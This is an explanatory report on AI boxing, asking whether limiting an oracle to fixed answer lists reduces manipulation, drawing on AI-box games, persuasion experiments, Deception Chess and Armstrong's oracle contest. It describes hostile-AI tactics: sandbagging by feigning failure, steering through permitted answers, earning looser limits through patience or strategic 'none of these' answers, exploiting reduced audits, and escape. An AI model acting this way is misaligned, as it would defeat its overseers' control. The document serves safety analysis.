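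A theorem in complexity theory shows that exchanges like this can settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take an extremely long time. One such question is whether a shorter proof exists. The AI would have to show that no proof of 900 symbols exists before the search could move on to 901. A simple program inside the box would ask the questions, and people would see only its verdict. If the search succeeded, it would deliver the one proof in the prescribed form, regardless of the AI's goals.

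The AI can still refuse to take part. It might solve the problems that lead towards one plan and pretend to fail at those that lead towards another, until the operators give up on the plan it dislikes. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests trying different AIs on problems of varying difficulty to see whether any are pretending to fail, or fixing in advance which question will follow each result. The second approach would require the operators to plan the whole project before they knew which problems the AI could solve.

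Nobody knows how much extra work the AI would have to do to give an interactive proof, even for a problem it had already solved. The operators also have to state their question mathematically. Engineers can do this for some programs and circuits, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a cure for cancer, so the scientist with two candidate cures still has to run the trials.

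## Is there evidence that restricting answers reduces manipulation?

No published experiment seems to have tested Yampolskiy's protocol as a whole. A proper test would need an adviser that might be hostile and knows more than the people questioning it. The adviser would answer some of them in free text and others only by choosing from a list written in advance. Experimenters would then compare how much damage it did in each group. Existing studies cover only parts of this. Most are about persuasion, which answer lists are best at limiting, and very few are about steering, where the lists are least effective.

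### Playing the AI in the box

The best-known evidence is a role-playing game that Yudkowsky began in 2002. One person plays an AI in a box and another plays the gatekeeper, the only person who can release it. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by answering "no" to everything, but has to keep talking.

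Yudkowsky played the AI in March and July 2002 and promised his opponents $10 and $20 if they kept him in. Both let him out. People then offered him stakes of thousands of dollars, and he played three more games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he reports that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, partly because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, Justin Corwin played another 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. The wiki doesn't give Corwin's exact score, but it reports that both men got out in many games, though not all.

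Three wins in five games is very little data. The result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. They weren't, since Yudkowsky at first played only people who said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Nobody outside the games knows how he won, because his rules forbid both players from revealing anything except the outcome. He made this rule because he expected people who read the conversation to say they would never have fallen for it. He has disclosed only that he used no clever trick. The secrecy makes it hard to learn about restricted answers from these games, since the transcripts might show whether he needed long arguments or a few well-chosen sentences.

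Other players have had mixed results. Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game in which the gatekeeper released the AI. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. People are probably more likely to write up a surprising game than a dull one, so the published accounts can't be used to estimate a success rate.

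The game is harder on the gatekeeper than a real box would be in at least one way. A commenter on the last of these games said he would tell a real AI that he'd think overnight and ask some other smart people. The rules don't allow this, because the AI player can declare that a week has passed. But the game is also easier in that the AI player is human, and a real AI might be more persuasive.

The rules also leave out steering. If the gatekeeper accepts the blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape, the AI player still hasn't won, because the gatekeeper didn't decide to release it. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which accepting such a gift would count as a loss for the gatekeeper if a third person judged it to be a trap, but said he had no time to run it himself. So the games are weak evidence that free text can persuade some people to open a box. A player who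 could type only "yes" or "no" would presumably do much worse, but it would be more interesting to know what that player could get the gatekeeper to do short of opening the box.

### Persuasion with fewer words

We now have much better evidence on free text from real AIs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person arguing for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

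The AIs were more persuasive than every group of people. Ordinary participants acting as persuaders moved opinions 4.7 points further than the control chat, and the AIs moved them 8.2 points further than those participants did. The AIs also outperformed professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics themselves and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, while canvassers who had raised money for the same charity raised them by about 7 pence.

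For restricted answers, the most useful part is an experiment that made the AI write at human length and speed:

| Persuader | Words per message | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 294 | about 14 |

The limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. This result, from a large randomised experiment, is the closest thing to direct evidence that a narrower channel reduces an AI's influence. But the limited AI kept about 70% of its effect with less than a fifth of the words per message. Its 55 words could still carry up to about 1,600 bits by the earlier formula, so the experiment did not test anything close to a yes/no answer. The experiment also slowed the AI down, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from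 length alone.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's edge came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. The limits cut these from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well. The AI lost roughly 2.6 points each time the number of claims halved (4.2 points over 1.6 halvings). If that rate held from twelve claims down to one, the AI would lose another 9.3 points over 3.6 halvings and have almost no effect. This extrapolation is this report's own and goes far outside the data, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But it fits the common-sense expectation that someone who may make only one claim will change few minds about politics.

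Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. This suggests that operators might struggle to discount the false parts of a boxed AI's free text, although experts who had been warned would probably do better than people chatting for a survey.

Among participants who answered a second survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for public opinion but less reassuring for a boxed AI, because a gatekeeper only has to stay persuaded long enough to open the box.

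### Bare answers and explained ones

An operator who has asked a question and plans to act on the answer doesn't need much persuading. Studies of decision aids come closer to this situation. In these experiments, an AI recommends one of a few options, and a person decides whether to follow the recommendation. Some participants see only the recommendation, while others also see reasons for it, so the experiments measure the effect of removing the reasons fairly directly.

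*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much-cited set of these experiments with 1,626 participants. In two tasks, participants judged whether a beer or book review was positive or negative, so the AI's recommendation carried at most one bit. The third task used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with four possible answers each. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the comparison group saw its recommendation and its confidence.

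People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. In a smaller pilot study, this effect was weaker when the explanation also highlighted the evidence for the other answer.

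If explanations are as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones, operators lose little by removing them from an untrusted AI's answers, and doing so prevents one form of manipulation. Newer experiments complicate this argument.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that combined several kinds of data. Some participants saw only the overall recommendation, while others also saw separate advice for each kind of data, a written explanation, or both. Participants responded correctly, by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, in 61.8% of trials with only the recommendation, 63.9% with an explanation added, and 66.9% with both additions. The gain came from people following the advice more often, and they got no better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that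 could be due to chance.

So the bare recommendation didn't make people selectively sceptical of bad advice. They still accepted about six in ten wrong recommendations and rejected many good ones. Across the whole experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding the AI was about twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to fix one.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit from explanations, again on LSAT questions. The AI alone got 60% right. Participants who saw only its prediction got 48.5% right, and those who also read an explanation written by a language model got 72.5%. With explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of the correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones, the best figures of any group on both counts. (The two rates account for the result exactly, as 0.6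 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%.)

The group that saw only the AI's predictions would have scored higher by copying it every time. To score 48.5%, they must have rejected at least 19% of its correct predictions. They also recovered from wrong predictions less often than the group that saw explanations. Limiting an AI to an answer list therefore lowers people's accuracy even when the AI is honest, by 24 percentage points in this experiment.

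The newer results plausibly disagree with those of Bansal and colleagues because the newer explanations were good enough to check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can follow the argument and see where it fails. A claim about how a drug behaves in the liver is much harder to check this way. If this is right, explanations help most on questions where people could verify the answer anyway, and a boxed AI's reasons would be least useful on questions like the choice between two cures.

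Adding links to sources to a bare answer may be safer than adding reasons. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on language models, while links to sources made them more likely to reject wrong answers. Operators of a boxed AI could get some of the benefit of sources without letting the AI say more, by having people collect the evidence on each option before they ask. The review also mentions that making it more worthwhile to verify an answer reduces overreliance, as does forcing people to stop and think, although people like that less.

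In all these experiments, the AIs' wrong answers were mistakes, and their explanations weren't designed to mislead. A hostile AI could choose an answer and write the explanation most likely to make people accept it. That strengthens the case for leaving explanations out, but none of these experiments measured the effect of deliberately misleading explanations.

### Advisers who want the player to lose

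Chess offers a safe way to study hostile advice, because programs already play far better than any person. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a player gets advice from an oracle whose goal is either to help the player or to make the player lose. The goal is chosen at random, and the player knows the odds but not the result. Yampolskiy's work on safe questions and Armstrong's on oracle designs are both relevant to the proposal, and both men co-wrote the paper.

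Varying the oracle's messages from a single suggested move to several moves with reasons would come close to testing restricted answers directly. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so naming one carries about 5 bits, and doing so on each of 40 turns carries about 200. Because all the moves belong to one game, the experiment would also show what an adviser can do with many small answers whose consequences combine.

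Miller and colleagues suggest measuring how trustworthy an oracle has to be before its advice is worth hearing. If players did best to ignore it whenever the chance that it was friendly was below 40%, that would be worse for the oracle approach than a threshold of 20%. In their simple example, a prize is behind one of N doors, and only the oracle knows which. A player who can open one door should follow the oracle's advice if the chance that it is friendly is greater than 1/N, which is 10% with ten doors and 50% with two.

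Below the threshold, a hostile oracle that always lied would reveal useful information. With two doors and a 20% chance that the oracle is friendly, the player could open the door it didn't recommend and win 80% of the time. A cleverer hostile oracle would tell the truth 37.5% of the time, so that the advice was right exactly half the time overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5) and therefore useless. It couldn't reduce the player's chance of winning below 50%, though, because the player can always ignore the advice and pick at random. This small original calculation is encouraging about one-off questions with equally acceptable options, but it assumes the player knows the odds that the oracle is friendly, and nobody knows those odds for a boxed AI.

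In chess, a hostile oracle also has to stay believable, so it needs to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly a few turns later. This requires knowing how people see the board as well as how to play. Helpful oracles can also struggle to be believed, since the best move may look strange and a hostile oracle can repeat anything a helpful one says. To see how far the advice influences a player, Miller and colleagues suggest making the player choose a move before hearing it. Afterwards, the player could only keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed. Operators of a boxed AI could simply write down their own answer before reading the AI's.

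People have since tried a rougher version in *Deception Chess*, where a weak player called Alex played a chess program with help from three stronger players. One was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose. They all talked freely in a group chat for about two and a half hours. Alex won, and he said judging the suggested moves was much easier than thinking of them. But he thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer, one of the two liars, was the honest adviser.

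Aphyer had planned to win Alex's trust with good advice and betray him later, but the program played so badly that the game ended before he could. He made one serious attempt at sabotage, when the honest adviser supported a queen move that looked strong. Aphyer talked Alex out of it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. A chess program's analysis later showed that the worry was correct and that the lie had probably saved Alex from a blunder. Later in the game, Alex rejected a good move from the honest adviser because it involved a sacrifice and looked suspicious.

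The liars sometimes influenced Alex without arguing. Once, when the other two advisers recommended a move, aphyer said it was fine but he might play a different one, and Alex played aphyer's move without further discussion. The other liar suggested the first big mistake of the game, a pawn advance, and met little resistance. A bare suggestion from a trusted adviser can be enough to sway someone, and limiting the adviser to a list of answers doesn't prevent that.

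This was a single game, the advisers were only moderately stronger than Alex, and they could write whatever they liked. The organiser later said that he never arranged more than two games. The result is some evidence about how hard it is to identify a liar, but not about whether Alex would have done better or worse if the advisers could only have named moves.

### When the adviser chooses its mistakes

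Removing free text very probably stops most persuasion of the kind used in the box games and the political conversations. The experiments don't justify the same confidence about steering, because in most of them the adviser either was trying to change somebody's mind or had no aim.

The error rates from studies of decision aids may understate how often people would accept wrong answers from an AI that is trying to steer them. Suppose people reject 70% of wrong recommendations on half of the questions, but only 10% on the other half. If the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the questions, people accept 60% of them. If the AI lied only on the second half, people would accept 90% of its lies. These numbers are invented, but people almost certainly catch wrong answers more often on some questions than on others, and an AI that understood people well might work out which.

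The problem is worse when the AI knows much more than its operators. Bansal and colleagues list earlier studies in which the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. On average, people who overruled the AI made their answers less accurate. A boxed AI worth consulting would have a similar record, and sensible operators would learn from it to follow the AI without much thought. They would then do very little to resist a rare, deliberate lie.

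People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out quickly that it was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants got advice from a language model, learned the right answer after each question, and adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. According to the paper, such quick feedback may be the exception, since people who act on financial or career advice may wait a long time to learn whether it was good. The water company would get its feedback within a week, but the scientist with two cures would wait years for his, and he could infer very little about the AI's motives from a single wrong answer.

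The chess proposal could provide some of this missing evidence without anyone building a dangerous AI. Experimenters could give human players a much stronger adviser, choose at random whether it is hostile, and let it name only a single move in some games and write freely in others. If hostile advisers did nearly as much damage with single moves as with free text, restricted answers would be a weak defence against steering. But chess players know what winning is and learn the outcome within hours, so even if restriction worked in chess, that would be weaker evidence that it works for questions whose consequences take years to appear.

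## Are there enough useful safe questions, and would operators keep to them?

An early critic of Yampolskiy's paper, writing on the forum LessWrong, couldn't see how anyone would construct a safe question for a nontrivial case, or what would stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to "relax the constraints bit by bit". Either problem could occur without the other, since operators might find plenty of good questions and then gradually drop the limits, or might keep to limits that left them nothing worth asking.

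### Can a harmless answer be worth having?

The doubt that safe questions are useful beyond trivial cases is partly justified. A question is safe only if the operators would accept every option on the answer list, and then it may not matter much which one the AI picks. When the choice matters a great deal, at least one option is probably bad enough to rule the question out.

Searches like the one through 1,000 archive boxes don't have this problem, because a wrong answer wastes little effort and a right one saves a lot. So useful safe questions exist, and the critic's doubt is too strong as stated.

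But a short list limits how much the AI can help as well as how much harm it can do. If an option chosen at random would succeed with probability q, an answer of k bits can raise that to at most 2^k × q, by the same reasoning that capped the damage from malicious answers. If one experiment in a million would lead to a cure, letting the AI choose between two random experiments raises the chance to at most two in a million. To be sure of naming the right one, the AI has to choose from the whole million, which takes about 20 bits. Someone also has to check that every experiment on the list is acceptable, which at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

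The operators can avoid most of this work if a rule generates the list, such as "every line of this program" or "every square on this map". If it is harmless to reread any line of a program, it is harmless to reread the line the AI names, and nobody has to review the lines one by one. This only works if the reviewers can vouch for everything the rule produces. They couldn't do that for "any page of 2,000 characters", which would let the AI write free text.

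### Armstrong's contest

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would get useful information from an oracle without increasing the risk. His announcement, *Contest*, gave entrants until the end of August to post questions for either of his two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle and the counterfactual oracle. He set aside $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. After seeing some of the entries, he added that entrants should decide how long an episode lasts and how to score the oracle's answer. The oracle could run only once per episode and had to get its reward before the episode ended.

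Two contributors, William_S and Wei_Dai, shared the prize for the low-bandwidth Oracle, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020).

William_S proposed using the oracle to criticise plans, such as a plan for building an AI that shares people's goals. People first list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle picks one. Its choice competes with a random one, as in Armstrong's research-funding example. The oracle gets its reward if people found its choice more useful to think about.

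Thinking about any of these criticisms is harmless in itself, so the question comes close to meeting the conditions. A hostile oracle could still steer people away from the criticism that matters. If one of 20 lines of criticism leads to a fatal flaw, picking two at random finds it 10% of the time. If a hostile oracle makes one of the picks, the chance falls to about 5%. The loss is small unless people assume that a plan must be sound because a superintelligence helped them look for flaws.

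Wei_Dai's entry uses the oracle to find crimes that somebody is committing or planning. The oracle names a location on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search that place and, if they find enough evidence, search whoever it implicates more intrusively. The oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime was. Wei_Dai noted that a government could use this to run a minimally intrusive police state.

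The answer is quick to check, and the evidence is normally there whether or not the oracle names the place. But the list of possible answers is enormous. If the map has squares ten metres across, small enough to pick out a house, and there are ten places to look in each, an answer carries about 46 bits. Operators would also find it hard to accept every option. A hostile oracle could send investigators to the home of the official responsible for keeping it boxed, and even a search that found nothing might frighten or discredit that person.

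Another entry seems safer than either winner. The oracle names a location in a program and a type of bug, experts look for that bug there, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious the bug is. With a million lines of code and four types of bug, an answer carries about 22 bits, but a wrong answer only wastes the experts' time. The entrant pointed out that people could use the bugs for attack as well as for defence. That danger comes from the operators, not the oracle, and a short list of allowed answers would not reduce it.

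Several losing entries have problems under Armstrong's rules or the conditions for a safe question. One asked for the most likely reason we see no signs of aliens, but nobody could score the answer by the end of any reasonable episode. Another asked which private prison company's inmates would reoffend least over four years, and would have settled the oracle's reward only after eight years. An entry about natural disasters let the oracle name any combination of neighbourhoods to evacuate. With 100 neighbourhoods, that answer would carry 100 bits, and a false alarm could cause a whole city to be evacuated.

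One entrant wanted to ask how few bits a malevolent oracle would need to do significant harm. The operators could then use the answer to set their budget of bits, but that would let the AI choose its own limits. It would have an obvious reason to overstate the number, and the operators could prove it wrong only by suffering the harm.

In the most general entry, people list possible courses of action, carry out the one the oracle picks, and later reward the oracle according to how good the consequences were. A commenter on *Contest* pointed out that this could fail if a hostile AI were about to appear elsewhere and one of the listed actions would stop it. The hostile AI could give the oracle the maximum reward if it won, so the oracle would pick a different action. This can happen even if the oracle cares only about the current episode, as long as the hostile AI could win before the episode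 ended.

Wei_Dai also won the prize for the counterfactual Oracle, for entries that used it to automate or speed up difficult human work. In one, the oracle predicts the best posts that researchers would write on an AI safety forum if nobody saw its prediction. Its answers would be whole articles, while the winning low-bandwidth entries only tell people where to look, which gives a fair idea of how much usefulness is lost by limiting answers to a short list.

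### What the AI can point to

The contest entries and Yampolskiy's cancer example suggest a few broad uses for restricted answers:

| Use | Example | Where the options come from | When people learn if it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Which line of this program has the bug? | Every line of the program | Within hours |
| Choosing a design to test | Which of these 200 alloys should we cast first? | A recipe that people vary step by step | Within weeks |
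| Short forecasts | Which water main will burst this week? | A map of the pipes | Within a week |
| Ordering research | Which of these five theories should we test first? | The researchers' own ideas | After months or years |

The company can't check the forecast if it repairs the pipe that the AI names, because nobody then learns whether the pipe would have burst. The company could inspect the pipe for cracks before repairing it, but it would then be rewarding the AI for naming a cracked pipe, which is slightly different from naming one that would burst.

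Research loses the most when an AI must choose from a short list of answers, because the right answer can be on the list only if someone has already thought of it. In 1970, doctors mostly blamed stomach ulcers on stress, diet and too much acid. An AI that had to choose among those three could not have told them that a bacterium causes most ulcers, which researchers discovered in the 1980s. If the list had included "none of these", the AI could have told them that the main cause was something else, but not what it was.

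One contest entrant accepted this kind of loss. The entrant first suggested having a counterfactual Oracle predict the text of a book or screenplay that would raise public support for research into extending human life. In a later version, people would commission several screenplays and a low-bandwidth Oracle would rank them by expected impact. This removed the risk that the Oracle would slip subversive messages into the text, but the entrant conceded that the film might have less impact.

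A list made by rule can recover some of the missing ideas. Suppose the doctors had asked which entry in a medical dictionary best named the main cause of ulcers. A dictionary of 100,000 entries allows an answer of about 17 bits, and "bacterium" would be one of the options. If the AI had chosen it, the doctors would have started by looking for a bacterium, though they would still have had to work out which one and prove that it was responsible.

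After the contest closed, somebody suggested a more elaborate version for finding the most serious flaw in a design for a safe AI. The oracle would highlight lines of the design and up to three paragraphs from a huge collection of papers and forum posts that together came closest to identifying the flaw. The oracle could thus explain itself to some extent without writing any text. But three paragraphs chosen from a million carry about 57 bits, and a large enough collection probably contains some very persuasive paragraphs.

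These methods weaken the triviality objection a lot for searches and somewhat for research. They also make the other objection harder to answer. A single dictionary word seems harmless, but operators who found it useful would soon want more, and ten words are enough for the AI to write a sentence.

### How the limits would loosen

The AI may get its limits relaxed without doing anything dishonest. Suppose that a laboratory starts with two options per question and doubles the length of the list after every 50 answers without a mistake. After 500 correct answers, the AI can choose from 2,048 options and has sent up to 2,750 bits, compared with at most 500 if the list had stayed at two options. A hostile AI that was prepared to wait would earn these extra options just as an honest one would. The laboratory would probably feel that it had been careful, because each step was small and followed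 a good record.

The same record would make audits look wasteful. If an auditor had found nothing in three years, a laboratory that needed to save money could easily justify cutting back. If it went from auditing one answer in five to one in twenty, the chance that ten deliberate errors would all escape detection would rise from 11% to 60%, and nobody would notice the difference.

An AI that wanted looser limits could also push for them within the rules. It could answer "none of these" whenever the list of allowed answers was short, and answer very well when it was long. The operators would conclude, perhaps correctly, that short lists were holding the AI back. They couldn't easily tell whether it was doing this on purpose, because an honest AI would also answer "none of these" if the short lists were badly made.

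A fast AI would have plenty of time to plan this. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was impractical for similar reasons. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. At that speed, one day for the masters would be about 2,700 years of thinking for the prisoner. Vinge wrote that over the years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. An answer list rules out such advice, but it doesn't stop the AI from studying how the operators react to each answer.

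Some of the contest's participants wanted to give an oracle more power. In one of Wei_Dai's entries, a counterfactual Oracle predicts which action a committee would recommend, and the operators then carry out that action, which may be to ask the oracle something else. When another entrant proposed that the oracle predict useful messages from people's future selves, Wei_Dai observed that the two ideas were much alike. The main difference was that Wei_Dai's connected the oracle directly to machinery so that it could act faster, while the other kept a human in the loop. No one had been tricked into suggesting the direct connection; people thinking about safe oracles had noticed that waiting for a human slowed the system down.

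The entrant who had proposed the messages, cousin_it, won $150 for finding a flaw in this approach. If a hostile AI came to exist during the period an oracle was predicting, the AI could write the message that the oracle predicted. If several oracles covered overlapping periods, they could pass the message further back in time. A commenter on *Contest* suggested never running one oracle while another could still predict its answers, but added that "people will be tempted to bend it" to get more power.

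Competition would add to the temptation. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, a collection of ideas for confining AI, Turchin (2021) estimates that a full containment system could take hundreds or thousands of person-years to build and cost billions of dollars. He expects developers in an arms race to have neither the time nor the money. He also points out that effective boxing gives an advantage to projects that care less about safety, because a well-boxed AI can't stop them. A company that asked its AI a hundred yes/no questions a year would be competing with companies whose AIs wrote entire programs.

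These arguments suggest that operators would probably relax the rules gradually, but nobody has observed this with a boxed AI. The arguments apply most strongly to a company that has to earn money from its AI. A research team studying a dangerous system for a few months would have much less reason to relax the rules, although it might still get impatient.

### Rules that survive a good record

The obvious remedy is to fix the limits before the AI has answered anything. The operators could cap each list at 16 options and the total number of questions at 100, and decide that nothing the AI does can change either number. A simple counter could cut off the output after the last question. The AI would then gain nothing by being patient, since a perfect record would lead to the same limits as a poor one.

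A fixed rule also prevents the operators from adjusting to experience. If a limit of 16 options turns out to be far too cautious, they can't raise it. And whoever owns the machine can always remove the counter. The rule therefore works better if the people who would gain from breaking it don't have the power to change it. For example, one group could write the questions, another approve the lists and run the audits, and a third decide whether to act on the answers. The group in charge of the limits wouldn't need to see the answers, so the AI would have no way to impress its members.

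Turchin proposes similar protections for operators. He wants written rules for everything they do, supervisors who watch them as air traffic controllers watch pilots, and delays that give them time to think before important decisions. A group would have to discuss any communication with the AI, and no single person could release it. He also suggests using a narrow AI to monitor operators for drowsiness and changes in emotion. He compares the group to an aircraft crew, whose members often make mistakes but usually catch each other's. But a crew has a strong shared interest in landing safely, while everyone in a laboratory may want to get more out of the AI.

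He also argues for limiting how many times people use a powerful AI. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, people can use it 1,000 times and still have a 90% chance of avoiding one. If a successful laboratory keeps going, that chance falls to 37% after 10,000 uses and about 0.005% after 100,000.

Limiting how many questions operators ask can conflict with limiting how much information they receive. To keep the number of uses low, Turchin suggests asking an oracle just once for the code of a simpler AI that would search for drugs to extend life. That single answer could be thousands of lines long, and the operators would then run it. A limit on the number of questions can therefore lead operators to ask for more in each answer, so they need limits on both.

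### How much is a bit worth?

A more flexible proposal, posted on LessWrong in 2022, came out of a training programme for AI alignment researchers. Under this proposal, researchers should open a channel to a boxed AI only if what they expect to learn is worth more than the added risk of manipulation. They should start with the tests that teach them the most per bit. A page of free text can carry about 1,400 times as many bits as an automatic test that reports a percentage, so it would have to teach them about 1,400 times as much to be worth the same per bit.

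The proposal concludes that removing a researcher, or a tool for inspecting the AI's inner workings, may make a laboratory safer if the AI is capable enough. This is because the AI might manipulate each additional person who reads its output, and an inspection tool can also carry messages from the AI.

The authors admit that raw bits may not be the best measure. The same amount of information is less risky if people have time to examine it, and it is hard to predict how much information an experiment will yield. Steering is another problem, because in the worst case each yes/no answer doubles the risk.

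An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that each yes/no answer is worth 1 unit, that a disaster would lose 10,000 units, and that random answers would cause a disaster with a probability of one in a million. After k answers from a hostile AI, the expected loss could be as high as 0.01 × 2^k, while the benefit is at most k. It is then best to stop after seven answers, or after ten if every answer were worth ten times as much. So under worst-case assumptions, making the answers far more valuable justifies only a few more of them. A laboratory that treated every bit as equally risky would allow many more answers.

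The proposal also recommends slowly asking for more bits as researchers become more confident in the AI. This is reasonable if their confidence comes from understanding how the AI works, but if it comes from a long run of good answers, asking for more bits is the gradual relaxation that the early critic feared.

The proposal includes a "Box Contest", based on Yudkowsky's role-playing games, to measure the risks. One player is a researcher who has a list of scientific questions and earns points for each correct answer. A team of experts in persuasion plays the AI. The researcher decides which of the permitted channels to open, and loses many points if the AI gets out. The average score over many games would show how well a kind of box balances safety against usefulness, and other people could then try to design better ones.

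This would improve on the original games, since the researcher would have a reason to want answers as well as a reason to refuse. It could test gradual relaxation directly if each game lasted weeks and the researcher could buy longer lists with points. But like the original games, the contest penalises only escape, so the organisers would need to add a penalty for harm done through permitted answers.

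The proposal also addresses competition. If every organisation able to build such an AI agreed to use the same tested boxes and accept the same level of risk, none would gain an advantage by loosening its limits. The paper expects such an agreement to be difficult and assumes that, without it, overconfident managers or fear of rivals would eventually force researchers to release the AI.

### One layer among several

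Turchin expects little from restricted answers by themselves. He writes that limiting an AI to short text messages may make it safer, "but not much", and cites the role-playing games as evidence. But short messages leave far more room for persuasion than a list of four districts, so the games are not strong evidence against answer lists.

His plan resembles the layered safety systems of a nuclear power station. It starts with an AI designed to be less dangerous. Monitors then watch for the "treacherous turn", when the AI starts working against its owners. The next layer is isolation, which includes restricted answers as a small part, and the last is a set of emergency measures for an AI that has already escaped. He calculates that if each of 30 measures had a 90% chance of failing, there would be only about a 4% chance that all of them failed, which assumes that they fail independently. If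 an AI could defeat most of them in the same way, such as by winning over the people who run them, 30 measures might be hardly better than one. He thinks that such a system might contain an AI of about human-level intelligence but not a superintelligence.

He adds that a complex containment system could make its owners overconfident and encourage them to do more dangerous experiments. Answer lists seem to carry this risk because they look strict and are easy to explain to a worried manager.

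Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, makes a more favourable case in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He advises that if developers knew superintelligence was only ten years away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers instead of a general-purpose agent. He does not claim that this would be safe, and he warns that an oracle would still have an incentive to escape so that it could get more computing power and control the questions people asked it. Since he is comparing two dangerous machines, a restricted oracle only needs to be useful enough that people are willing to build it first, even if it is less useful than an agent.

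### What developers do in 2026

Developers have mostly built agents. Leading AI systems in 2026 write free text of almost any length, run programs and use the internet. A commenter on the 2022 proposal listed papers in which OpenAI and DeepMind had already given language models access to the web, and complained that DeepMind's paper didn't discuss the security risks. The usual defence was that the models were too weak to do any damage, but the commenter thought this set a bad precedent for stronger ones.

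Operators also can't assume that the box will contain the AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

No major laboratory appears to restrict its leading models to fixed answer lists as a defence against manipulation. Many simpler systems choose from a fixed list, but for other reasons. A spam filter, for example, has two possible answers because its users need only two. Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote in 2017 that weak manipulative oracles already existed in the form of programs that select news to reinforce their readers' opinions. Such a program can influence people just by choosing among articles that others have written, and nobody checks the whole list for articles that readers would regret seeing.

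Limits on outgoing data can resemble restricted answers but usually serve another purpose. A company may cap the data leaving its computers to stop thieves, or the AI itself, from copying the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. These files are very large. If the weights take up a terabyte and the cap is a gigabyte a day, copying them takes about 1,000 days. The same cap would let through 500,000 pages of text a day, far more than an AI would need to persuade somebody.
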